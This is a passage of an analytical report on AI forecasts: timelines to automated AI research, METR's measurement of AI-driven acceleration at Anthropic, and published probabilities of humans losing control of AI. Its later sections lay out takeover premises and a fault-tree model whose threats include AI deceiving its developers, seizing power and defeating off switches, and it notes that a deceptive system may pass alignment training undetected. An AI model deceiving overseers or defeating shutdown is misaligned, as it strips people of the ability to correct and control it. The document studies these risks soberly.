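| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 4.95 | 25 | September 2028 |

The choice of target has little effect on the forecast date. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the figure the full model gives in its median case, delays the date by less than four months, whereas making the doubling time twice as long delays it by 21 months.

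The 4x is the average answer in an internal Anthropic survey from April 2026. The 1.2x is the top of the 1.04x to 1.2x range that METR found in a study of software developers. METR thinks this range was too low, because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between such sources. They include a private estimate of 1.7x for AI research work as a whole, from Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

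To estimate the doubling time, the forecasters started with Anthropic surveys in which reported uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. They lengthened this to 3.5 months because the model behind the last survey, Mythos Preview, was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo used five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

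Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant overestimate does not change the trend's doubling time. Suppose employees always report three times the true gain. A reported 4x (a 300% gain) is then really 2x (a 100% gain), but their earlier 1.25x was inflated in the same proportion, so the gain still doubles at the same rate. At 3.5 months per doubling, correcting the present level delays the milestone by five or six months. The error is more serious if employees have become more enthusiastic over time, because that accounts for some of the apparent growth. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic staff survey was little evidence about the overall level of risk, citing the sample size, the wording and previous research on how badly people answer such questions.

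Coding uplift also differs from research uplift. By Amdahl's law, a project that spends half its time on coding goes only 1.9 times as fast if AI makes the coding 20 times faster. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate research uplift from Anthropic's growing output of code, and notes that others at METR disagree with the method. One reader replied that easier coding lets a team test more product ideas but doesn't improve the ideas.

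In the full model, uplift doubles faster as AI takes over more of the coding and speeds up its own improvement. The August version also allows for the time needed to train new models before software discoveries take effect, which makes a very fast rise to superintelligence less likely.

### How the forecasts moved

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. When they published it in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but their median estimates were later. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* used a slightly more demanding coding milestone, the superhuman coder, which does coding tasks 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. Lifland's model put this milestone in December 2028, but he distrusted the model and gave 2030 as his own estimate.

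| Published | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, median later | Superhuman coder in 2030 | |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder in late 2029 | Automated Coder in early 2032 | New model, with less help from AI before coding is fully automated |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Time horizons growing faster than expected |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue anchors |
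| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher likely in 2027 | Same | METR's study of Anthropic |

The December model put full coding automation three to five years later than its predecessor did, according to the AI Futures Project, and within four months Kokotajlo had reversed well over a year of the delay in his own forecast. Revisions this large suggest that the uplift calculation is not accurate to the month. In August, Halstead's version of the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which leaves a 20% chance that the milestone comes later or never.

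The team also checks its dates by grading the old scenario against events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found in February that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised this to about 75%, and by August the estimate was 70–90%. At 75% of the scenario's pace, an event it puts 21 months after publication, in January 2027, would take 28 months and come in August 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months and come in March 2028.

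A single pace averages measures that can differ widely. In August, the speed-up that AI gave to research was far behind the scenario, partly because the team had decided that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high. In November, the team calculated that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. The actual speed-up cannot have changed that much in three months, so most of the difference must come from new information about what was already happening.

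Other forecasters have put probabilities on similar events. Greenblatt gives just under 30% for full automation of AI R&D by the end of 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives 60% for a milestone he defined himself. The two forecasts may be for different events, so the numbers don't necessarily conflict.

### The speed-up at Anthropic

The November revision rests mainly on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including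 other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given less than a 4% chance of so large a speed-up by November. Someone who trusted that model should also have doubted the measurement. For example, if METR's methods would produce such a reading 80% of the time when the speed-up was real and 10% of the time when it wasn't, a 4% prior would rise only to 25%. Lifland and colleagues updated much further in November because they decided the model was wrong.

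The team kept the model but discarded every simulated future that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining futures, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Requiring the futures to also match a smaller speed-up of 1.2x in May pushed the date later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The team concluded that 2027 was likely, and its members gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

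Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) points to the computing power companies use for experiments as a likely cause. A company with more chips for experiments can test more ideas even if its AI contributes nothing.

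Another possible explanation, from *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running page of short posts), is that Anthropic adopted large-scale reinforcement learning (RL) later than OpenAI. Each company's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed once. OpenAI's did so in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which companies train by RL to work through problems before answering. Anthropic's did so in late 2025. Epoch AI, which maintains the index, also found that reasoning models improve two to three times as fast as other models.

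METR partly accepts this alternative, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If a new training method caused the change, Anthropic's progress in 2027 should continue at about its new speed, whereas it should keep accelerating if AI is doing more and more of the research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over that period.

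The finding also bears on Anthropic's safety threshold, which concerns AI doubling the speed of progress. Cotra thinks the company has already met this threshold, and reports that it told investors it "may imminently meet" it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic's July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, although METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

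### Time horizons near their ceiling

METR's time horizons have become less useful because the best models now complete most of the tasks in the test. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans about 3.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, it is too wide to distinguish a model from one released more than a year later. Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months after the previous record-holder, whose time horizon was about five hours.

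METR could add longer tasks, but to time each one it would have to pay skilled people to work on it for days or weeks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were getting harder to measure.

A time horizon also depends on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' time horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks, and two or three times shorter on tasks picked at random from the work inside AI companies. A model with a 10-hour time horizon in METR's tests might have a horizon of 200 hours on the easy-to-check tasks and only three to five hours on typical company work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people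 share METR's graph, which measures software engineering, as evidence that AI will soon replace much of the world's office work.

Wiblin's objections, about messy work and reliability, concern the same gap. The agent running the Stockholm café got no signal that ordering 120 eggs was a mistake. AI research is partly like software, where a program either runs or crashes, and partly like the café, where a bad decision may look fine for months. Reliability matters more as projects get longer. On ten-step projects where nobody corrects mistakes, an agent that succeeds at each step 80% of the time finishes about one in nine, while an agent that succeeds 99% of the time finishes about nine in ten. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes does much better, which may be why models do so well on work that is easy to check.

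The best evidence that models can handle the less well-defined part of AI research is preliminary. The August update cites early results from P-Zero Research, a new organisation, in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research taste, the ability to pick promising experiments. But the tasks had checkable answers, and AI already tends to perform best on such tasks.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the company trains it to be an assistant. It doesn't have the kind of ceiling that time horizons have. In November, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, which is 7.1 times as fast.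 At the new rate, loss falls about as much in six months as it did in the previous three and a half years.

If AI had caused the steep line, that would be strong evidence that the feedback loop was under way. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model released around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The steep line could therefore reflect a backlog of research, in which case it should flatten once the backlog is gone.

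Loss is also an imperfect guide to what a finished model can do. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning (RL), which happens after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which published Anthropic's own loss curve in December, also notes that loss does not reflect what RL adds.

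The ECI and another capability index, MCI, do not show the sharp break in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, the loss data are a poor basis for a date, though they are a good reason to watch 2027 closely.

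### From a research date to a control date

All the AI Futures Project's dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The team made this explicit only in August, after noticing that some members had been assuming it while their published notes implied the opposite. If a forecaster gives a superhuman AI researcher a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 assuming the fastest feasible development, but sees a one-in-four chance that governments or companies will delay it past that date, the overall probability is 45%.

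The dates also describe what AI will be able to do. Getting from there to a loss of control takes several more premises:

1. Nobody slows the work down enough to change the date.
2. AI that can write all the code also learns to choose research well enough to do without people.
3. Skill at AI research leads to skill at other things, or is dangerous enough by itself. Tadepalli thinks this is where people with later dates mostly disagree, because AI may need data from other fields that it can't get quickly. METR's study of Anthropic has no bearing on it.
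4. The resulting systems have broad access to computers, money or institutions, because people grant it or because the systems take it.
5. The systems act against the people in charge of them, or people come to depend on them too heavily to take the work back.
6. Monitoring, off switches and outside defences fail. Under the stricter definitions, people must also be unable to recover afterwards.

Small disagreements about these premises can matter more than large ones about the research date. Suppose two forecasters both give premises 1 and 2 together a 60% chance of holding by 2028. One gives each of the other four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, while the other gives each of them 50%. The probability that all six hold is then about 25% for the first forecaster and under 4% for the second.

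The chain describes only one route to losing control. Institutions could come to depend on AI without any superhuman researcher, and a company's staff could lose track of their models' aims well before the Automated Coder arrives. People could therefore lose control before or after the research date. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues), a report on an expert workshop, says some observers expect automated research to leave people less able to understand and control AI, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

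Lifland and colleagues are firmly in the first group. They wrote in November that companies are "not on track to align" a superhuman AI researcher, and that using a misaligned one to improve AI would leave people in an extremely bad position. This is their judgement about premise 5, and they do not test it or give it a probability in their model.

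## Published probabilities of losing control

Other forecasters estimate the chance of the outcome directly, without estimating each premise behind a loss of control. Their estimates range from 2% to about 50%, but they cover different outcomes and deadlines. Group results in the table are medians.

| Date | Who answered | What has to happen | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Joseph Carlsmith | Power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe | 2070 | 5% |
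| June–October 2022 | Forecasting tournament: 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 2.13% and 12% |
| October 2023 | AI researchers published at leading conferences | Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
| April 2025 | AI 2027 scenario | AI takeover | None | 2030 in one of two endings, with no probability |
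| February 2026 | 59 AI safety leaders | "Human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" | Before 2100 | 25% |
| 2026 | Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | AI takeover | Ten years | 35% |
| April–July 2026 | 111 US national security practitioners | AI operates outside human control | Ten years | 33% |
| May–June 2026 | LEAP's expert panel | AI causes the deaths of over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 10% if AI progress is rapid, 2% if slow |
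| June 2026 | Scott Alexander, co-author of AI 2027 | People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity | None | Most likely in the late 2030s or early 2040s |
| June 2026 | A fault-tree model | People lose control of advanced AI that can act strategically by itself | 2070 | 12.8% |
| September 2026 | Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI "could kill all humans" | Ten years | Over 10% |
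| November 2026 | Paul Christiano, alignment researcher | AI takeover | 6–12 months | Possible, with no probability |
| November 2026 | Nikola Jurkovic, METR | AI destroys or disempowers humanity, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | End of 2030 | About 50% |

### One in three within ten years

Of all these people, only the practitioners answered a question about losing control that didn't mention takeover, permanence or deaths. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues invited 350 people through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others. The 111 who finished answered more than 70 questions and could claim $150 each. The project had support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely.

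Few respondents gave answers near the median of 33%. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%, clustering at both ends of that range. The finding that 87% of respondents put the chance at 10% or higher is more robust, because it doesn't depend on where the middle of a divided group falls.

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues defined AGI-like systems for the survey but published no definition of operating outside human control. Respondents' other answers suggest that most did not take it to mean a catastrophe. Only 26% saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and the rest typically answered 1% to 5%. A majority put the chance of AI-driven extinction within 50 years below 1%. Someone who answered 33% for lost control and 5% for the catastrophe must think that fewer than one in six losses of control would kill more than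 10 million people.

The survey's foreword states that a majority of respondents put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they find acceptable. That majority is 61% of the 56 people who gave concrete answers to both questions, or about 34 of all 111 respondents.

The practitioners also disagreed about advance warning. Asked whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, 39% were confident, 39% were sceptical and only 5% were very confident. This question was about the arrival of AGI, although the foreword treats the answers as disagreement about whether people would see a loss of control coming. Someone could expect plenty of warning of AGI but none of a loss of control. A question about AI agents that exceed their limits is more relevant to loss of control. Asked whether operators could detect the problem, intervene and restore safe behaviour, 48% said it depended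 entirely on how the system was built, and 26% thought it difficult or impossible.

### Permanent disempowerment

The 59 safety leaders answered before attending a small summit on existential risk. Their median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The question covered both extinction and permanent disempowerment, and respondents interpreted disempowerment differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence, even if no present-day humans were left. A third wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

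The best evidence on how a question's wording affects the probabilities people give comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, which 2,778 researchers answered at least in part. The survey used three wordings of a question about the probability of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 5% when the stated cause was "future AI advances" and 10% when it was human inability to control AI.

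Logically, the second figure should not be higher than the first, because inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could end in extinction. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The practitioners' question also named loss of control, which may have raised their answers, though nobody has tested by how much.

The third wording added a 100-year deadline to the first, and the median was also 5%. Either the researchers thought nearly all the danger would come within a century, or they paid little attention to the deadline.

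### Forecasts by individuals

Carlsmith's 5% is useful because readers can inspect its parts. According to Hadshar, who wrote about the 2022 tournament with the Forecasting Research Institute, Carlsmith gave four conditional probabilities:

- 65% that people will be able to build capable, planning, strategically aware systems by 2070, at a feasible cost
- 80% that they will have strong incentives to do so
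- 40% that safe systems will be much harder to build than ones that seek power but look attractive enough to use
- 65% that some systems will then seek power in ways that do great damage, perhaps more than $1 trillion

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 14%. Including the further steps from that damage to a permanent catastrophe reduces the figure to 5%. Carlsmith therefore thought a hugely expensive failure of control was nearly three times as likely as a permanent one. He later raised his estimate for a permanent catastrophe to over 10%.

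Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of an AI takeover in the next ten years at 35% in an online discussion of the safety leaders' survey. His figure is slightly above the practitioners' median for AI operating outside human control, even though a takeover is a more demanding condition. He mostly agrees with Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would kill about half of living people and carry about a 25% chance of literal extinction within 300 years. On these figures, some people would survive most takeovers but would not be in charge. The chance that a takeover happens in the next ten years and leads to extinction would be about 9%.

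Faisal (2026), in *AI Researcher Warns Humanity Faces a 'Coin Toss' on Survival by 2030*, quotes an open letter that Jurkovic wrote to his family for Thanksgiving. Jurkovic saw a 5% to 20% chance that people would be unable to celebrate the holidays at the end of 2027, and a 50% risk to humanity by 2030 if there is no "substantial deliberate slowdown". Deccan Chronicle's headline, *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026), leaves out that condition. A reader who accepts Jurkovic's 50%, but sees a one-in-three chance of such a slowdown and thinks it would cut the risk to 10%, would put the overall risk at about 37%.

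Christiano's forecast has the shortest timeframe but includes no probability. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano sees potential for an AI takeover within six to 12 months and wants a pause. "Potential" here could mean a 2% chance or a 40% chance.

Alexander's *My AI Opinions* (2026) defines the point of no return as the point after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate humanity. People could pass it even with perfectly friendly AI, so the date marks when they will depend on AI's good intentions, not when anything bad happens. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this point comes less than three years after AGI, a 50% chance that it comes less than ten years after, and a 75% chance that it comes less than 50 years after. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes around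 the late 2030s or early 2040s. He calls the numbers a "hand-wavey attempt" to combine his other guesses.

Alexander separately estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point will want to eliminate humanity, or 50% if companies did only as much for safety as ordinary business incentives encourage. If the AIs don't eliminate humanity, he sees a 30% chance that something else permanently curtails human potential, such as AI loyal to an abhorrent regime, or a nuclear war. The combined chance of these outcomes is 44% (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30), but some of them involve no loss of control over AI.

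AI 2027, a scenario often quoted as a forecast of takeover by 2030, has two endings. Its creators said in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that they wrote the ending in which humanity loses by choosing the continuation they found most plausible at each step. A story written this way can still be unlikely as a whole, because the probabilities of its steps multiply.

The year 2030 is also late by Kokotajlo's own reasoning. In the story, a company's staff defer to a misaligned AI by about September 2027, and a committee then has to decide whether to stop using it. If the point of no return is the committee's decision to keep using the AI, it comes more than two years before the takeover. The team later moved its forecast for superintelligence back to 2034 but gave no new date for the end of humanity, according to the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its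 possible destruction of humanity*.

Low individual estimates seldom come with a date. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who considers the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%. Hadshar also lists Fodor's estimate of a 0.0005% chance of extinction by 2120.

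### Estimates of deaths

Hubinger's figure of more than 10% is an estimate of human extinction. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) gives no deadline in its headline, but Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), which relays a BBC report, gives the next decade. Someone's estimate of extinction is a minimum for their estimate of losing control only if they expect the killing to come from AI that nobody controls, since a terrorist group with an obedient AI could also cause mass deaths.

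The same is true of the ninth wave of LEAP, which Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes. The panel considered a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die by its end, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. The experts gave separate answers for a world where AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant and for one where it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work:

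| Deadline | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

None of these figures is the experts' overall probability. Someone who gave rapid progress a 30% chance and applied the slow-progress figure to all other cases would put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 4.4%. The chance of losing control could be higher than any of these figures, because people could lose control permanently without anyone dying.

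The same wave asked about a milder outcome, an AI-driven event that would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. The median LEAP expert saw a 62% chance of such an event before the end of 2050. If it happened, the experts saw even odds that it would come by 2035. Together these figures give about 31% by 2035, close to the practitioners' 33% by mid-2036. Panellists most often expected such events to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure. The questions differ, and an obedient AI could cause this damage, but the similar numbers are a reason to suspect that many practitioners were thinking of a serious accident rather than the end of human rule.

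In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (2026), the physicist Kaveh argues that forecasters neglect the physical side of extinction. He accepts that superintelligence is possible, but points out that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and that nobody could prepare a coordinated global attack undetected. This is a good objection to the 2030 ending of AI 2027, in which AI kills everyone to make room for factories and solar panels. It applies much less to losing control, because switching off an AI that runs a country's payments and power grid would be ruinous even if the AI had not built a machine civilisation. The AI would still need people to maintain its hardware, which could give them some bargaining power.

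### Yearly rates

Turning each estimate into a constant hazard rate, counted from the date of the forecast, puts the different deadlines on one scale:

| Estimate | Constant yearly rate |
|---|---|
| Jurkovic, 50% by the end of 2030 | about 16% |
| Shlegeris, 35% in ten years | 4.2% |
| Practitioners, 33% in ten years | 3.9% |
| Safety leaders, 25% before 2100 | 0.4% |
| Fault-tree model, 12.8% by 2070 | 0.3% |
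| LEAP experts, 10% by 2100 with rapid progress | 0.14% |
| LEAP experts, 2% by 2100 with slow progress | 0.03% |

Treating both rates as constant makes the practitioners look ten times as worried as people who work on AI safety for a living. It also implies that the practitioners expect a 95% chance of losing control by 2100 and that the safety leaders see only a 4% chance of extinction or disempowerment in the next ten years, though neither group said this.

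The safety leaders, whose median date for AGI was 2033, probably expect most of the danger within a few years of its arrival. If 15 of the 25 percentage points in their estimate fell in the first ten years, their rate would be about 1.6% a year until 2036 and 0.2% a year afterwards. Their ten-year figure would be nearly half the practitioners', and the stricter condition of permanence could explain the remaining difference.

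Forecasters who give probabilities for several deadlines can spread the risk unevenly over time. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' median for an AI catastrophe was 0.01% by 2030, 0.73% by 2050 and 2.13% by 2100. A constant annual rate fitted to the 2100 figure would give about 0.2% by 2030, more than 20 times their median. The LEAP experts' answers for rapid progress instead imply a risk of about 0.2% a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. They seem to expect a dangerous period, after which the risk falls if people survive.

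Uncertainty about the yearly rate also makes the estimated rate fall over time if control isn't lost. The middle half of practitioners' answers ran from 15% to 75%, which imply constant rates of 1.6% and 12.9% a year. Someone who finds these two rates equally likely should start with an estimate of about 7%. After ten years without a loss of control, the higher rate would seem much less likely, so their estimate for the next year would be about 4%, even if AI had become no safer.

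If the researchers in the AI Impacts survey ignored the 100-year deadline, they would have given much the same probability for a 50-year one. Dividing that probability among 100 years instead of 50 gives a lower yearly rate only because the question set a longer deadline.

### Severity, wording and respondents

The 2022 tournament allows two fairly clean comparisons, because the same people answered questions about different outcomes, and different people answered the same questions. Hadshar gives these medians for 2100:

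| | AI experts | Superforecasters | Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 10% of humanity dies | 12% | 2.13% | 5.6 |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 3% | 0.38% | 7.9 |
| First row divided by second | 4 | 5.6 | |

Changing the severity of the outcome therefore changed the answer by a factor of four to six, and changing the respondents changed it by a factor of six to eight. In the AI Impacts survey, changing the stated cause changed the median by a factor of two. This suggests that wording matters less than severity or the choice of respondents, as long as the wording doesn't change the severity, but it often does. The practitioners' question left "outside human control" undefined, so its wording also left the severity unclear.

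The safety leaders' 25% is 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction. Multiplying a factor of six for the difference in severity by a factor of eight for the difference in respondents gives 48, which would explain most of that gap, although four years of AI progress between the two surveys must also have had some effect. The calculation is rough because nobody asked the tournament's forecasters about disempowerment without deaths.

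Disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains little of the gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk. After the tournament, some participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 assuming AGI arrives by 2070. The experts said 6% and the superforecasters 1%. Without that assumption, the same people had said 2% and 0.225%, so the assumption narrowed the ratio between the groups only from about nine to six. The remaining disagreement is about what happens after AGI arrives, including whether people would hand critical systems to AI and whether they could defend themselves against it.

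### A fault-tree calculation

The one estimate in the first table that comes from a formula uses a method from industrial safety. A fault tree lists the threats that could cause an accident and the barriers that should stop each one. The accident happens if a threat occurs and all its barriers fail:

P(loss of control) = sum over threats of [P(threat) × P(barrier 1 fails) × P(barrier 2 fails) × ...]

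The model has six threats. These are its central inputs:

| Threat | Chance it occurs by 2070 | Chance each barrier fails | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI rapidly improves itself | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.6% |
| AI gathers power and resources | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 2.0% |
| AI deceives its developers | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.7% |
| People can no longer correct AI's values | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.5% |
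| AI defeats the off switch | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.2% |
| People use obedient AI as a weapon | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.5% |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to 12.4%. The published figure of 12.8% comes from a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation 1,000 times with inputs drawn at random from a range around each central value. The simulation raised the estimate by less than half a percentage point, so the result depends almost entirely on the inputs chosen.

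Those inputs are judgements taken from sources such as Carlsmith's report and the AI Impacts survey. According to the model's notes, several of the numbers are inferred from sources that contain no direct figure. The model's result agrees with expert estimates but doesn't independently confirm them, because expert estimates were among its inputs.

The 90% interval, from 11.3% to 14.4%, is far too narrow. The simulation draws each of its 23 inputs independently, so a pessimistic draw for one usually cancels an optimistic draw for another. Real errors may all be in the same direction, since someone who is too optimistic about one barrier is probably too optimistic about the rest. The formula gives about 4% with every input at the low end of its range and 30% with every input at the high end.

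The formula also treats barriers as independent, which is doubtful when an AI is trying to get past them. A system that can deceive its monitors has probably also learned to look well behaved during alignment training. If the barriers against each threat failed together as often as their individual failure rates allow, the central inputs would give 38% instead of 12%. Other choices raise the total. The model counts power-seeking, deception and defeating the off switch separately, though all three could be parts of one event. It also counts malicious people using obedient AI, even though those people would still control it.

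The model's most reassuring result, an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if people lose control, appears to be a mistake. It was taken to mean that emergency measures would prevent most of the harm. But the severity formula already multiplies each consequence by the 12.8% chance that people lose control. Dividing 1.85 by 12.8% gives about 14, which is above the top of the scale because the model adds six consequences instead of averaging them.

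The exercise still has some value because it lets a critic dispute one number at a time, which nobody can do with the practitioners' 33%. It also shows which inputs most affect the result. Varying all six threat probabilities across their ranges moves the result between about 8% and 18%, while making shutdown mechanisms more or less reliable hardly changes it. This ranking depends on the same guesses, so it reflects the model more than the actual risk.

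### How far to trust the experts

People who answer surveys about AI risk tend to worry about it. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge this about their own sample. The foreword nevertheless says that the number of respondents was meant to keep the sample from leaning too far in either direction, but having more respondents doesn't by itself prevent that. Critics of the safety leaders' survey said the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a set of views, and an organiser largely agreed.

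Researchers in broader samples also gave worrying answers. AI Impacts wrote to everyone with a working email address who had published at six leading venues in 2022, and 15% responded. Senior researchers were less likely to take part, but their answers were similar. Of those with over 1,000 citations, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad long-run outcome, compared with 58% of all participants. Among people with 20 or more years in the field, the figure was 48%. The selection of respondents could explain why the safety leaders said 25% rather than 10%, but probably not why the researchers' answers were above zero.

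A respondent who doesn't know what "outside human control" means can't give it a meaningful probability, and a reader can't know which event the answer refers to. Defenders of such questions can say that officials have to act on vague worries and that a precise definition would have excluded somebody's main concern. Those are fair reasons to ask practitioners what they fear, but they don't justify quoting the answers as probabilities. The tournament and LEAP avoided the problem by asking about deaths, so their forecasts don't measure the chance of losing control.

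Small changes in the form of a question can also have large effects on forecasts. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the AI Impacts data on when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. Researchers asked for the year with a 50% chance typically answered 20 years away, while those asked for the chance within 20 years typically answered 30%. The practitioners gave a probability for a fixed period, the form that produced lower probabilities in the AI Impacts data. If the same effect applies to control, they might have named a year sooner than 2036 if asked when the chance would reach one in three. Framing effects are therefore a reason to distrust the exact number, but not to assume it is too high.

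The experts also disagree too widely for an average to mean much. In the 2022 tournament, the middle 90% of their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 ran from about one in a million to 37%, excluding seven people who answered exactly zero. Field surveyed 111 AI experts and found two opposing views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an agent that people may not be able to control. Academics averaged 2.93 on a five-point scale of agreement that people can always turn off AIs that behave badly, while safety researchers averaged 1.29, though there were only about ten of them.

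Field found that the least worried experts also knew least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Field concludes that teaching the basic concepts would help the debate. That may be right, but the correlation doesn't show that learning more would make the others worry, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers.

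People who disagree about the probability can still agree about what to do. When the tournament's participants divided an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent various catastrophes, both superforecasters and experts gave the largest share to preventing AI catastrophes. The superforecasters did this even though they rated nuclear weapons nearly twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100.

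Nobody has a record of forecasting such events. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on political and economic questions that resolved fairly soon. The tournament couldn't reward accuracy about 2100, so it rewarded people for predicting what other forecasters would say. The superforecasters who did best at this gave a median of 0.088% for human extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for superforecasters in general. This may not mean that better forecasters see less danger, because superforecasters' advantage over the experts came from predicting one another, and they are a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

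Forecasts with near deadlines will start to provide a track record. Someone might give equal weight to Jurkovic's estimate of a 50% chance by the end of 2030 and a sceptic's estimate of 1%. If humans are still in control when 2031 begins and nobody has slowed AI down, the weight on Jurkovic's estimate should fall to about 34%, which would count against it but come nowhere near refuting it.

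## How anyone would know the threshold had been crossed

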